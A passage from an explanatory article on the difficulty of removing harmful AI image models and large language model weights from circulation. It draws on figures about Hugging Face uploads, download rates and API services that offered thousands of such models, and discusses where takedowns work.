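The archive also depended on other companies. Wang and colleagues traced stored copies of about 2,100 of its models to Hugging Face, where just 424 accounts had uploaded them. Hugging Face could remove thousands of files at once by investigating those accounts. But it relies heavily on users to report problems, and about four-fifths of the collections had no description, so it would have to look for the files itself. Sites could share the hashes of files they had removed, but that would catch only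 exact copies.

Large language models may be harder to keep available than these image models, many of which are small add-ons. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at about a terabyte, so each copy costs more to store and takes longer to download. But a volunteer can still afford a few large disks, and someone who already has the file doesn't need a website to host it.

How quickly a platform acts also matters. At 3 million downloads a month, each week it waits adds about 700,000 downloads. The number of people is smaller, because one company's machines may fetch the same file many times, but the model stays available if even one person uploads it somewhere else.

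Removing a model can do more to stop people who use it without downloading it. Wang and colleagues found two commercial services that offered 3,930 of the harmful image models through an API. The services run the models on computers they control, so their customers don't need a powerful computer or any technical skill. Officials who can reach those companies can make them stop offering a model, which cuts off every customer who uses it there, even though the weights remain public.
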